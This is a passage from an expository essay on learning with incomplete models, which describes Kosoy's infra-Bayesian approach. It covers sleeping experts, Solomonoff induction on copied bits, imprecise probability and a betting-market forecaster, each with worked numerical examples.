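Here d is the distance per step between the true environment and the closest model in the class. If the class contains the true environment, d is zero and the average regret per step approaches zero over time. Otherwise the agent may keep losing d per step forever. Zanette and colleagues proved a result of this form for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Their hypotheses are value functions, which estimate the future reward of taking an action in a given state. Their measure of distance depends on both the environment and the class.

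To apply such a bound to copied bits, suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. Some rule outside the class determines the even-numbered bits, and the copying model is the closest one in the class. That model's probabilities are off by 1/2 at each even-numbered bit and exact at the others, so d is 1/4 on average. Over 10,000 bits, the main term allows 2,500 wrong guesses. An agent stays within this limit if it gets every copy right and guesses the even-numbered bits at random, or if it knows the even-numbered bits and guesses the copies at random.

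### Experts that predict only some of the time

The copying model does poorly because it has to forecast bits it has no information about. In 1997 Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Manfred Warmuth studied learners whose experts may abstain. An expert is "asleep" when it abstains and "awake" when it makes a forecast. For copied bits, we can use an expert that sleeps at every even-numbered bit and predicts a copy with probability 1 at every odd-numbered one.

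A Bayesian version of the method works like this:

1. Forecast the next bit with the weighted average of the experts that are awake.
2. After seeing the bit, multiply each awake expert's weight by q/m, where q is the probability that the expert gave to the bit and m is the probability that the learner gave to it.
3. Leave the weights of the sleeping experts alone.

The second step keeps the total weight of the awake experts the same, so all the weights still add up to 1 and no expert's weight can exceed 1. So if an expert starts with weight w, then w·(product of all its ratios q/m) ≤ 1. Taking logarithms, we find that over the steps when the expert was awake, the learner's total log loss exceeds the expert's by at most log₂(1/w).

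If the copying expert starts with weight 1/1024, the learner loses at most 10 bits in total on the copies, whatever the even-numbered bits are. For the sequence of zeros, suppose the copying expert and the rival model start with equal weights and the rival is always awake. The learner gives the first copy a probability of 3/4, the second 5/6 and the third 9/10. After ten pairs the probability is above 0.999. The ordinary mixture stayed at 2/3 forever. The learner does better here because the copying expert is asleep at the even-numbered bits and can't lose weight there.

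Kosoy points out that the copied-bit sequence is a case of sleeping experts if we care only about the next observation. But an expert that is awake must give a full probability distribution. Suppose that each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and we know only that the next one is odd. A sleeping expert has to divide the probability between 1 and 3 or make no prediction. We could handle this example by splitting each observation into two bits, with the first recording whether the number is odd. Other partial regularities might need different splits, and some don't reduce to single-bit predictions this way.

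Someone also has to include the copying expert in the class beforehand. Solomonoff's class already contains the copying model that treats the even-numbered bits as coin flips, but it also contains many other models that might predict the even-numbered bits better and the copies worse.

### Solomonoff induction on the copied bits

Hutter lists the problem about the copied bits as open problem 4g, "Prediction of selected bits", and Kosoy cites it as 4j. Hutter expected its solution to be useful more generally and linked it to a similar question about how well AIXI copes with complicated but irrelevant observations.

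Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised version succeeds. They consider a program f that reads the observations so far, always finishes, and either predicts the next bit or abstains. For example, if every second bit copies the one before it, f can repeat the last bit after an odd number of observations and abstain after an even number. If f predicts infinitely often and is always right, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the bits f predicts tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

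The normalisation is necessary because some programs in the mixture stop producing output. If M(x) is the total weight of programs whose output begins with x, then M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), and the difference is in effect a probability that the sequence ends after x. The unnormalised forecast for the next bit b is M(xb)/M(x). The normalised forecast is M(xb)/(M(x0) + M(x1)), which leaves out the possibility that the sequence ends.

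The proof concerns the programs that predict a wrong copy. Because f always finishes, we can compare any program's output with f and cut the output off at the first disagreement. With this cutoff, a program that first errs at a certain bit describes a finite string ending at that bit. Such descriptions are rarer than programs whose output merely begins with the string, because they must also determine where it ends. As the string gets longer, their share of the weight tends to zero, and so does the probability of a wrong copy. Lattimore and colleagues took this last step from an unpublished result that four other mathematicians had shared with them privately.

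The unnormalised mixture can fail because some of its programs stop producing output. Suppose a program is given a number n and builds a string one bit at a time. Whenever it finds that the mixture's weight for one possible continuation exceeds 2^−n, it adds the opposite bit. Each addition gives up at least 2^−n of the remaining weight, so the process must end, and then neither continuation has a weight above 2^−n. But because the program needs only n to build the string, the string has a weight of at least roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n. For n = 100, K(n) is at most about 13 plus a constant. Nearly all of the string's weight therefore belongs to programs that produce nothing after it.

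Lattimore and colleagues join strings like this together and double every bit. On the resulting sequence, the mixture repeatedly gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before a copy. The failure is in the probabilities more than in the guesses. Normalising divides the weights of 0 and 1 by the same number, so a learner that guesses the more probable bit makes the same guesses with or without normalising, and it eventually guesses every copied bit correctly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think that the failure happens for some universal mixtures and not for others.

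Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version of the unpublished result. Their preprint proves the normalised theorem by a different method, which also shows how fast the errors shrink. The error at a copied bit is the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the wrong value. If a program of k bits can decide whether a string fits the pattern, the sum of the squared errors over all time is at most a constant times k⁴·2^(2k). The sum is finite, so the errors tend to zero.

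The sum of the errors themselves has no such limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns, there are arbitrarily long strings of length N on which this sum is at least of order log N/(log log N)². Their argument covers copied bits. Similarly, if the error at the n-th copy were 1/n, the squared errors would add up to less than 1.65 however long the sequence was, but the sum of the errors would reach about 14 after a million copies and keep growing. By comparison, the learner with a copying expert of weight 1/1024 has a total error of at most 6.9 on the copies.

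The factor of 2^(2k) comes from the method of proof. For any pattern, Bauwens and Kuznetsov construct a second mixture that would keep the errors small. The universal mixture contains this second mixture with a weight of roughly 2^−k, so its errors might be about 2^k times as large, and squaring that factor gives 2^(2k). Adding ten bits to the pattern's program raises the bound more than a millionfold. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the true dependence on k is this steep.

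They have a much better bound for classification, as in the earlier example of labelled handwritten characters. If the labelling rule's running time stays within a fixed computable limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only a little faster than k³. The sum of the errors can still grow without limit, unless the learner uses a version of the universal mixture that takes the inputs as given and forecasts only the labels. This suggests that the ordinary mixture does worse because it must also forecast the inputs.

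These theorems cover only patterns without exceptions. None would apply if each odd-numbered bit repeated the one before it only 90% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues left such patterns as an open problem, along with patterns for which f sometimes runs forever.

### Distant forecasts

The guarantees for all these forecasters concern the next observation. Kosoy explains that, for arbitrary sequences, there usually isn't enough training data to guarantee anything about longer forecasts. In 10,000 bits, a learner can test 10,000 forecasts of the next bit but only ten non-overlapping forecasts of the next 1,000 bits. It can never finish testing a forecast about the entire future.

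We can extend the log(1/w) bound to forecasts of a single bit 1,000 places ahead by running 1,000 learners in rotation. Each learner makes a forecast, waits for the result and updates its weights before forecasting again. Each has an excess loss of at most log₂(1/w), so their total excess loss is at most 1,000 times that, or 10,000 bits if w is 1/1024. Over the first 10,000 forecasts, this allows an average excess loss of one bit per forecast. A learner that always gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2 satisfies the same bound without learning anything.

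The learner could instead chain its next-bit forecasts together to predict further ahead. In the realizable case this works eventually, by merging of opinions, but a false model that predicts the next bit very well can be useless for predicting distant bits. For example, on a sequence that alternates between runs of 1,000 zeros and runs of 1,000 ones, a model in which each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.999 has a log loss of only about 11 bits per 1,000 observations. Chaining its forecasts gives a probability of 0.57 that the bit 1,000 places ahead will match the current one, but in fact the two always differ.

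### Actions that change later observations

Hutter distinguishes decisions that don't affect the environment from those that do. Taking an umbrella has no effect on the weather, but a patient may die from the wrong treatment, and a chess player may lose the game by one mistake. In the first case, the learner can work out afterwards how every other choice would have turned out, but in the second it can't, because other choices would have led to different observations.

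Ordinary regret can be badly misleading when the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 999·1 = 1,004, while an agent that always cooperates earns 3,000. Yet the defecting agent has no regret, because ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, and defecting was the best reply to each of them.

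An agent generally has to follow a policy for 1,000 steps to find out how well it does over 1,000 steps. Trying a hundred policies in turn would take 100,000 steps, even if no trial changed the environment for the later ones. But one bad trial may spoil all the later ones, as the first defection does in the game above. Hutter reported in 2009 that researchers had extended expert advice to some problems with actions, but that the full reinforcement learning case was still open.

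Actions also affect which false model a Bayesian comes to believe. Berk's theorem applies when the data don't depend on what the learner does, which *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls exogenous learning. When the data do depend on the learner's actions, the model closest to the truth under one action may be far from it under another. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that the learner's belief then concentrates near the models that fit best under the mix of actions taken so far. As the learner's beliefs change, its actions change too, and this may change which model is closest.

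For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three buttons. Buttons A and B each pay $1 with probability 0.5, and button C always pays $0.60. The agent has two models, both correct about C. In the first, A pays with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8. In the second, A pays with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. The agent always presses the button it expects to pay the most.

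When the first model has more weight, the agent presses B. The results fit the second model better, so the second model gains weight until the agent switches to A, where the results fit the first model better again. One of the models always has at least half the weight, so the agent expects at least $0.65 from the button it presses. It never tries C, and on average it earns $0.50 a press when it could have earned $0.60. The nearest model is off by 0.3 on one of the buttons, so the agnostic bound permits a loss of up to $0.30 a press, and the agent can keep losing an average of $0.10 a press forever without exceeding it.

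## What an incomplete model is

The learners described so far either assigned probabilities to bits they knew nothing about or could abstain only on whole observations. An incomplete model lets a learner state a pattern without predicting anything else. Kosoy defines it as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. An environment satisfies the model, and the model is true, if the set contains the distribution that generates the observations. The model specifies only what holds for every distribution in the set and leaves open which one generates the observations.

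A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. So if p and q are in the set, so is λp + (1 − λ)q for every λ between 0 and 1. When there is only one bit to predict, a distribution is a single number, the probability of a 1, and the convex sets are intervals. Kosoy gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 as an example in the interview with Filan. A complete model is a set with only one member.

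Incomplete models combine two kinds of uncertainty. Each member represents uncertainty with probabilities. The agent also has Knightian uncertainty about which member is true, meaning that it does not assign each member a single probability of being true.

### Four examples

The incomplete copying model is the set of all distributions in which, with probability 1, every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The set is convex because if p and q both give an event probability 1, so does any average of them. Its members include the fair coin whose tosses are copied, the sequence of zeros, and sequences that no program could produce. The device that runs the learner's program and outputs the less expected bit also satisfies the model, since Kosoy allows the environment to react to the forecasts.

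If an observation is a whole number from 0 to 3, an incomplete model can specify that the number is odd and nothing more, which a sleeping expert couldn't do. The model is then the set of probability distributions that give 0 and 2 no probability and split all of it between 1 and 3 in any proportion.

A model can also restrict probabilities without ruling out any observation. Suppose there are three possible observations, and the model requires each to have a probability of at least 0.1 whatever came before. This describes any process that we watch through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. If the process itself would produce an outcome with probability s, the sensor shows it with probability 0.1 + 0.7s, which is never below 0.1. Conversely, we can write any three probabilities of at least 0.1 in this form, so the model allows exactly what such a sensor could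 show. The model doesn't restrict the process itself, but it does imply that the probability of a given outcome never appearing in 100 readings is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

The last example is the set of all distributions. Every environment satisfies this model, so it is always true, but it gives no information. For any event that is neither certain nor impossible, some distributions in the set give it probability 0 and others give it probability 1.

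### Why convexity costs nothing

Suppose a set contains only p and q. Before the first observation, someone secretly tosses a coin to decide which of the two will generate the sequence. The distribution of the observations is then an average of p and q, but the sequence still comes from one or the other. A forecaster that succeeds with probability 1 under p and under q therefore succeeds with probability 1 under the average. Kosoy notes that her main theorem extends in this way from any set to its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Adding these averages to the set also leaves a policy's lowest expected payoff unchanged, because its expected payoff under an average lies between its expected payoffs under p and q.

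Despite convexity, we can say that a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4 if we model an infinite sequence of tosses. The average of the two distributions then describes picking one of the two coins at random and tossing it repeatedly, so the long-run frequency of heads is still either 1/4 or 3/4. We can't say this about a single toss, because convexity requires us to also include the average probability, 1/2.

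Convex sets can't express some claims about the distribution itself, such as independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two events that are independent under both of two distributions, p and q. Each event has probability 1/3 under p and 2/3 under q. A convex set that contains p and q also contains their equal average, which gives each event probability 1/2. Independence would then require both events to happen with probability 1/4, but the average gives 5/18. This matters if the set represents a committee whose members all agree that the events are independent, but much less to a forecaster, who sees only one sequence and could never tell whether it came from the average or from one of its two components.

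### Why an average cannot replace the set

Filan asked Kosoy why an ordinary Bayesian couldn't take a mixture over the whole convex set. She replied that any such mixture makes definite predictions about the bits the set leaves open.

The fair coin is one average of the ways the even-numbered bits might behave. It assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to between 48% and 52% of the first 10,000 even-numbered bits being 1s, although the copying pattern gives us no reason to expect this. Averaging over coins of every bias instead assigns probability 1 to the frequency of 1s converging. But the frequency doesn't converge if the even-numbered bits alternate between runs of 0s and runs of 1s, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

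Other averages have the same problem. If every even-numbered bit is the opposite of what an average forecasts, as the device's bits were for the learner, the average gives the whole sequence probability zero. But the sequence still satisfies the incomplete copying model.

Averaging can also hide a danger from an agent that has to act. In the betting game where Omega chooses which of two questions to ask, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* replaces Bob with Ingrid, whose model is a set that includes every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Suppose she would bet yes on either question. In one member of her set, whenever it can, Omega asks a question she will get wrong, and she expects to lose $0.475 a round. In another, whenever it can, Omega asks a question she will get right, and she expects to gain 3/4·1.10 − 1/4·1 = $0.575. The average of the two is a gain of $0.05, which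 is what Bob expected. Unlike the average, her set still includes the possibility that the bet is a bad one, so Ingrid declines if she judges bets by their worst case.

### From vague models to specific ones

Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, whereas two different complete models can't, because the environment has only one distribution. For example, the sequence of all zeros satisfies the incomplete copying model, the model in which every even-numbered bit is 0, and the model that allows everything. A learner can rely on all three at once.

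A model is more specific than another if it is a proper subset of it, and whenever the more specific model is true, the other is true as well. For example, requiring each of the three sensor readings to have a probability of at least 0.2, which corresponds to a sensor that is random 60% of the time, is more specific than requiring at least 0.1. If we raise the requirement to 1/3, only the uniform distribution remains and the model is complete.

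The intersection of two models imposes every constraint that either model imposes. For example, we can intersect the incomplete copying model with a shifted version, in which each even-numbered bit after bit 0 repeats the bit before it. Each model alone leaves about half the bits open. Their intersection requires all the bits to be equal, so only bit 0 remains open.

Intersection corresponds to "and", and the convex hull of the two sets' union corresponds to "or". Kosoy explained to Filan that these operations give the models a kind of logic. It includes ordinary logic, because we can represent any set of possible sequences by all the distributions that give it probability 1. But it doesn't obey all the classical laws. Let A, B and C be the models in which a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Then "A or B" allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, so "C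 and (A or B)" is C. But "C and A" and "C and B" are both empty, so "(C and A) or (C and B)" is a contradiction.

### Conditioning on observations

To condition a model on a history, we discard the members that gave the history probability zero and update each of the others by Bayes' rule. If there are finitely many possible histories of the given length, the conditioned model is

M(y) = {p(· | y) : p is in M and p(y) > 0},

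together with the limit points of this set. It is convex if M is, because updating an average of p and q gives an average of their updated versions, with new weights.

In the copying model conditioned on the history 0 0 1, the next bit is 1 and copying continues from there. After 0 1 no members are left, so the observations have refuted the model. Continuous measurements need more care because every exact reading may have probability zero. Kosoy's definition allows any conditioned set that is convex, varies with the history in a suitably regular way, and includes the correctly updated version of every member. The set of all distributions always qualifies but makes the forecasts worthless, so we want the smallest set we can find.

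Conditioning a set can have the strange result of widening a precise probability into an interval. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether some statement is true. White writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement facing up. So the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads was 1/2 before the toss, but now it is the whole interval from 0 to 1. It would have widened in the same way if the negation had landed facing up.

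Philosophers call this dilation, and White regards it as a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the interval leaves out part of the belief. The two results lead to different sets, since one links heads to the statement being true and the other to it being false.

An agent can't learn by conditioning if its set of probability distributions is too wide. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the set contains every possible prior probability for the 90% coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 9, so ten heads multiply them by about 3.5 billion. But some priors in the set put the odds at 10^20 to 1 against that coin, so it remains very unlikely under them even after ten heads. The set's probabilities for the 90% coin still range from 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. If the prior probabilities range only from 0.01 to 0.99, ten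 heads raise them all above 0.9999999. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of such sets, accepted this result because he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that seldom has practical use.

For the same reason, a learner can't learn anything about the even-numbered bits from the incomplete copying model alone. Whatever the earlier bits were, the model's members give completely different predictions for the next even-numbered one. To find a pattern in those bits, a learner needs other incomplete models that describe it. In Kosoy's theory, a learner mostly learns which sets are true, and it can have a prior over the sets just as a Bayesian has a prior over distributions. Updating each member separately can also lead an agent to abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it.

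### Similar kinds of model

An approximate model covers everything but is slightly wrong, whereas a true incomplete model covers less and is exactly right about what it covers. A learner whose models are all biased coins settles on a probability of 1/2 for coin flips that alternate between heads and tails, which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* calls a reasonable approximation. The last section's sequence, with runs of one head, two tails, four heads and so on, has no such approximation. But if we number its flips from 0, every run after the first starts at an odd number and has an even length, so the sequence satisfies the shifted copying model exactly.

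A coarse-grained model merges some outcomes and gives probabilities to the merged ones. The claim "the next observation is odd" is coarse-grained because we can merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The sensor model is not coarse-grained, because if we merge two of its three outcomes, the remaining one can still have any probability from 0.1 to 0.8.

A model with hidden variables assigns probabilities even to quantities that the learner never observes. Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961 shows how this differs from an incomplete model. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A Bayesian can treat the number of blue marbles as a hidden variable and consider every number from 0 to 60 equally likely, which makes the probability of drawing blue exactly 1/3. An incomplete model can restrict that probability only to the range from 0 to 2/3.

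Sleeping experts come closest to incomplete models, but they forecast only the next observation. Before bit 1,000 arrives, the incomplete copying model implies that bits 1,000 and 1,001 will be equal, whereas the sleeping expert makes no forecast about bit 1,001 until bit 1,000 arrives.

### Imprecise probability and its critics

Kosoy told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began, and that infra-Bayesianism's main novelty was applying it to reinforcement learning. The distinction behind imprecise probability goes back to Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. He wrote that the measurable kind "is not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). In the same year, John Maynard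 Keynes argued that we can't always say which of two probabilities is greater.

Isaac Levi defended the use of convex sets of probability distributions from the 1970s onward and called them credal sets. According to the historical appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he thought that someone torn between two distributions should also consider every weighted average of them as a possible way to resolve the conflict.

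Betting offers another way to arrive at the same sets. Bruno de Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith dropped this assumption in 1961, and Walley built a full theory without it in a 1991 book. For a bet that pays $1 if a marble from Ellsberg's urn is blue, a cautious person might pay nothing but refuse to sell for less than $0.67. A person's highest buying prices are coherent exactly when they equal the lowest expected values over some set of distributions (formal appendix, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* (Miranda) presents prices, closed convex sets and collections of acceptable bets as three representations of the same assessments.

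Critics object that none of this is necessary because a precise prior can express ignorance. A Bayesian can give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin they know nothing about, but the two probabilities respond differently to evidence. With a uniform prior over the unknown coin's bias, seeing one head raises the probability of another to 2/3, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2.

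This is a good answer for coins, but it relies on there being one obvious way to spread the probability evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Jake Chandler that there may be several. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 km. If we treat all times as equally likely, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But taking less than an hour and a half means averaging more than 40 km/h, and if we treat all average speeds from 30 to 60 km/h as equally likely, the probability is 2/3. The set of all distributions doesn't have this problem, since it is the same set whether we describe the trip by time or by speed. Jon Williamson, who defends precise priors, answers that the terms we choose to describe the problem already reflect some of our evidence.

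People's choices about Ellsberg's urn are weaker evidence for sets of distributions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single distribution justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable. However, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are suspicious out of habit, since in real life someone who offers a bet often has some control over the odds.

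Philosophers who defend precise probabilities usually say that we lack them only because our computing power and self-knowledge are limited. Their opponents think that even an agent without these limits might lack the evidence to justify a precise probability. Kosoy's argument from computation is compatible with either view. Every environment is included in some precise prior, but the example of the device that does the opposite of what its forecaster predicts shows that no computable prior includes them all.

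### Partial realizability

Kosoy calls her setting "partially realizable" because the true environment must satisfy some incomplete model in the learner's class. The setting is also partially unrealizable, because an adversary may choose any environment that the model allows. The learner still needs a true description of a pattern in the world, but not of the whole world.

Any class can meet this requirement by including the model that allows everything. It is harder to include a true model that is specific enough to be useful. Suppose that in every block of ten pairs of bits, only the last pair fails to match. The incomplete copying model is then false. A weaker model, in which each copy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 whatever came before, is also false, because the last pair matches with probability 0. The model "at least nine pairs in every block of ten match" is true and convex,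 and after one mismatch it implies that the other pairs in the block will match. But the learner can use this model only if it is in the class from the start. If no true model in the class constrains the copies, Kosoy's theorem guarantees nothing about how well the learner predicts them.

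## Forecasting with incomplete models by a betting market

Bayes' rule multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the data. An incomplete model doesn't give the data a single probability to multiply by. For example, one member of the incomplete copying model assigns probability 1 to the observations 0 0 1 1, while another assigns them probability 0. Kosoy replaces Bayes' rule with betting. The learner considers a collection of gamblers who bet against its forecasts, and it chooses forecasts that limit how much each gambler can win. For each incomplete model in the class, some of the gamblers make money whenever the model is true and the forecasts conflict with it. Since their profits are limited, the conflicts must disappear over time.

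### Betting at the forecaster's odds

Suppose the forecaster gives probability p to the next bit being 1. A share that pays $1 if the bit is 1 then costs p dollars, and a gambler may buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A gambler that buys s shares makes a profit of s·(y − p) dollars if the bit is y, where a negative s means selling. By the forecaster's probabilities, every bet breaks even on average.

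Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, explain why betting is a good way to test forecasts. Their gambler, Skeptic, starts with $1 and may never go into debt. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, Skeptic has at most a 1/C chance of ever multiplying the dollar by C, and so at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Conversely, Ville proved that if the forecaster's distribution gives an event a probability below 1/100, some betting strategy turns $1 into more than $100 whenever the event happens. So whenever a statistical test would reject the forecasts, a gambler could have multiplied the starting money many times by betting against them.

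### A forecast that a bet cannot beat

A gambler can let the number of shares it buys depend on the price. Call this number S(p). A forecaster who knows the function S can choose p as follows:

1. If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The gambler then makes no bet.
2. If S(p) is always positive, announce 1. The gambler pays $1 for shares that can't pay more than $1.
3. If S(p) is always negative, announce 0. The gambler sells shares for nothing.

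In each case the gambler can't profit, whatever the bit is. If S is continuous, one of the three cases must apply, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another is zero somewhere in between.

A gambler with a discontinuous strategy can defeat every forecaster. Suppose the gambler buys one share if p is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. Suppose also that the bits come from the device in the second section, which outputs whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. (Vovk and colleagues credit this sequence of bits to Dawid.) The gambler then makes at least 50 cents in every round. But if the gambler has to change continuously from buying at 0.49 to selling at 0.51, it does neither at some price in between. Requiring continuity amounts to letting gamblers see the forecast only to a finite precision. The forecaster still can't predict the device's bits,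 but no gambler with a continuous strategy can profit from that.

Kosoy extends the argument from the next bit to the whole future. A forecast μ is now a probability distribution over infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far. A bet is a function β(μ, x) that gives the payout when the forecast is μ and the full sequence is x, and it has to be continuous in both. The price is the payout's expected value under the forecast, so the gambler's profit is

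β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

A bet that pays $1 if some event happens costs p dollars, where p is the event's forecast probability. The buyer gains 1 − p dollars if the event happens and loses p dollars if it doesn't.

For every continuous bet, there is a forecast at which this profit is never positive. The forecast has to put all its probability on the sequences with the highest payout, so the price equals that payout and the gambler can at best break even.

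The payouts depend on the forecast, so it isn't obvious that such a forecast exists. For each forecast μ, let K(μ) be the set of distributions that put all their probability on the sequences with the highest payout when the forecast is μ. This set is never empty and always convex. Also, if forecasts μₙ converge to μ, and distributions νₙ in K(μₙ) converge to ν, then ν is in K(μ). Under these conditions, the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that some μ belongs to its own set K(μ), and this is the forecast we need. For a single bit, the condition that μ belongs to K(μ) reduces to the three cases above.

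### Combining the gamblers

The forecaster can defend itself against many gamblers by treating a weighted sum of their bets as the bet of one large gambler. This large gambler never makes a profit if the forecaster chooses the right forecast. That alone isn't enough, because one gambler could still win without limit while another loses without limit.

Kosoy prevents this with budgets. When a gambler with budget b first places a bet that could bring its total losses to b, the construction shrinks the bet so that the losses can't exceed b, and cancels all its later bets. Some good gamblers need large budgets, so each gambler enters in many versions, with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The version with budget b gets weight 1/b³. Together, the versions of one gambler can lose at most

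1/1³ + 2/2³ + 3/3³ + … = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

after weighting. If we number the gamblers from 0, gambler k gets a further weight of 1/(k + 1)². The weighted losses of all versions of all gamblers therefore come to at most 1.64², or about 2.71.

Since the combined profit is never positive, one gambler can gain at most what the others lose, and they can't lose more than 2.71 in total. So if a gambler's possible losses stay limited, its possible profits do too. When this is true, Kosoy says that the forecaster dominates the gambler. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster that dominates them all. Gambler k doesn't start betting until step k, so only finitely many gamblers are active at any time.

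### The copied bits

For the copied-bit sequence, we can use a gambler that buys one share in every copy, just before the odd-numbered bit arrives. If p is the forecast probability of the copy, the share costs p and pays $1, so the gambler gains 1 − p each time. Suppose its weight is 1/4, and the other gamblers' weighted losses total at most 1. The combined profit is never positive, so

1/4 · (sum of all 1 − p) − 1 ≤ 0,

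and the sum of all 1 − p is at most 4. Each round in which p is below one half adds more than 1/2 to this sum, so there are fewer than 8 such rounds, however long the sequence is. Similarly, p is below 0.99 in fewer than 400 rounds.

We can watch this happen with a single opponent. Let a second gambler, with weight 3/4, treat the copies as coin tosses. It buys 1/2 − p shares, so it sells when the price is above 1/2. The weighted number of shares that the two gamblers buy between them is

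1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · (1/2 − p) = 5/8 − 3/4 · p,

which is zero when p is 5/6. At that price the copying gambler gains 1/6 a round. The coin gambler sells 1/3 of a share and loses 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/18. If its budget is 4/3, its weighted losses can't exceed 1, and its money lasts for 24 rounds. Over those rounds the sum of all 1 − p is 24/6 = 4, exactly the limit. After that only the copying gambler is left, it buys at any price, and the forecast for every copy is 1.

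The even-numbered bits don't affect this, because neither gambler bets on them. In the first section, the Bayesian mixture stayed at a probability of 2/3 for every copy because the copying model kept losing weight to its rival on the even-numbered bits. In the market, a gambler can keep losing money on the copies only if it wins money elsewhere, and the other gamblers' budgets limit how much it can win.

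The limit of 4 comes from the weight of 1/4. With a weight of 1/1024, the same argument would give a limit of 1,024, far worse than the 6.9 that a sleeping expert with that weight achieved. The limit is so high because the copying gambler buys only one share each time, however rich it becomes. In Vovk and colleagues' examples, Skeptic instead stakes a fixed fraction of its current capital. Suppose no gambler may go into debt, and the copying gambler starts with 1/1024 of all the money. If it always buys half as many shares as it has dollars, each copy multiplies its capital by 1 + (1 − p)/2. It can never own more than all the money, so its capital grows by a factor of at most 1,024, and the sum of all 1 − p is therefore at most about 17.

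The sleeping-experts method is a market of this kind in which every awake expert bets its whole weight. Each one divides its weight among shares in the possible next bits according to its own probabilities. If it gave probability q to the bit that occurs, and shares in that bit were priced at m, its weight is multiplied by q/m, which is the same updating rule as before. Unlike a sleeping expert, a gambler doesn't have to bet on every feature of an observation. For example, it can bet only that a number is odd.

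### Gamblers for any incomplete model

When the copying model is true, the copying gambler can't lose. But most incomplete models only restrict probabilities, so a gambler can at best expect a profit. Suppose that, according to the model, the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, whatever the earlier bits were. If the forecast is 0.2, the gambler buys a share and expects a profit of at least $0.10 under every distribution the model allows. If the forecast is 0.6, it sells a share and expects at least $0.15. If the forecast is between 0.3 and 0.45, the model gives no reason to bet. The gambler's bets must be continuous in the forecast, so they shrink to zero as the forecast approaches this interval.

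In general, the Hahn–Banach separation theorem guarantees that a suitable bet exists. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some payout has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. This step requires convexity. Suppose a model allowed only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 for a single toss, and the forecast was 1/2. Buying a share would gain $0.25 on average in one case and lose $0.25 in the other, so no bet would be profitable in both.

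Kosoy gives each gambler a tolerance ε. The gambler bets only when the distance r between the forecast and the model is greater than ε. Its payout is then at most r − ε, and its expected profit is at least r·(r − ε)/2. The expected profit is therefore always at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, a property Kosoy calls prudence.

A prudent gambler's expected profit eventually outgrows the effect of chance. Suppose the gambler expects a profit of at least 10 cents for every dollar it risks, and it has risked $10,000 in bets of about $1 each. It expects to be at least $1,000 ahead, while chance typically moves the total by only about $100. The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to show that, after the gambler has risked k dollars, the probability of falling more than k^(3/4) dollars short of the expected profit is at most exp(−√k/18). For $10,000, the probability of falling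 more than $1,000 short is at most 0.4%.

These probabilities shrink fast enough that, with probability 1, only finitely many such shortfalls happen. The gambler's losses therefore stay limited, and if it risked an unlimited amount of money over time, its profit would be unlimited. But the forecaster dominates the gambler, so the gambler's profit is limited. The total amount it risks must then be finite, so its bets shrink to zero, and the distance between the forecast and the model falls to ε or comes arbitrarily close to it.

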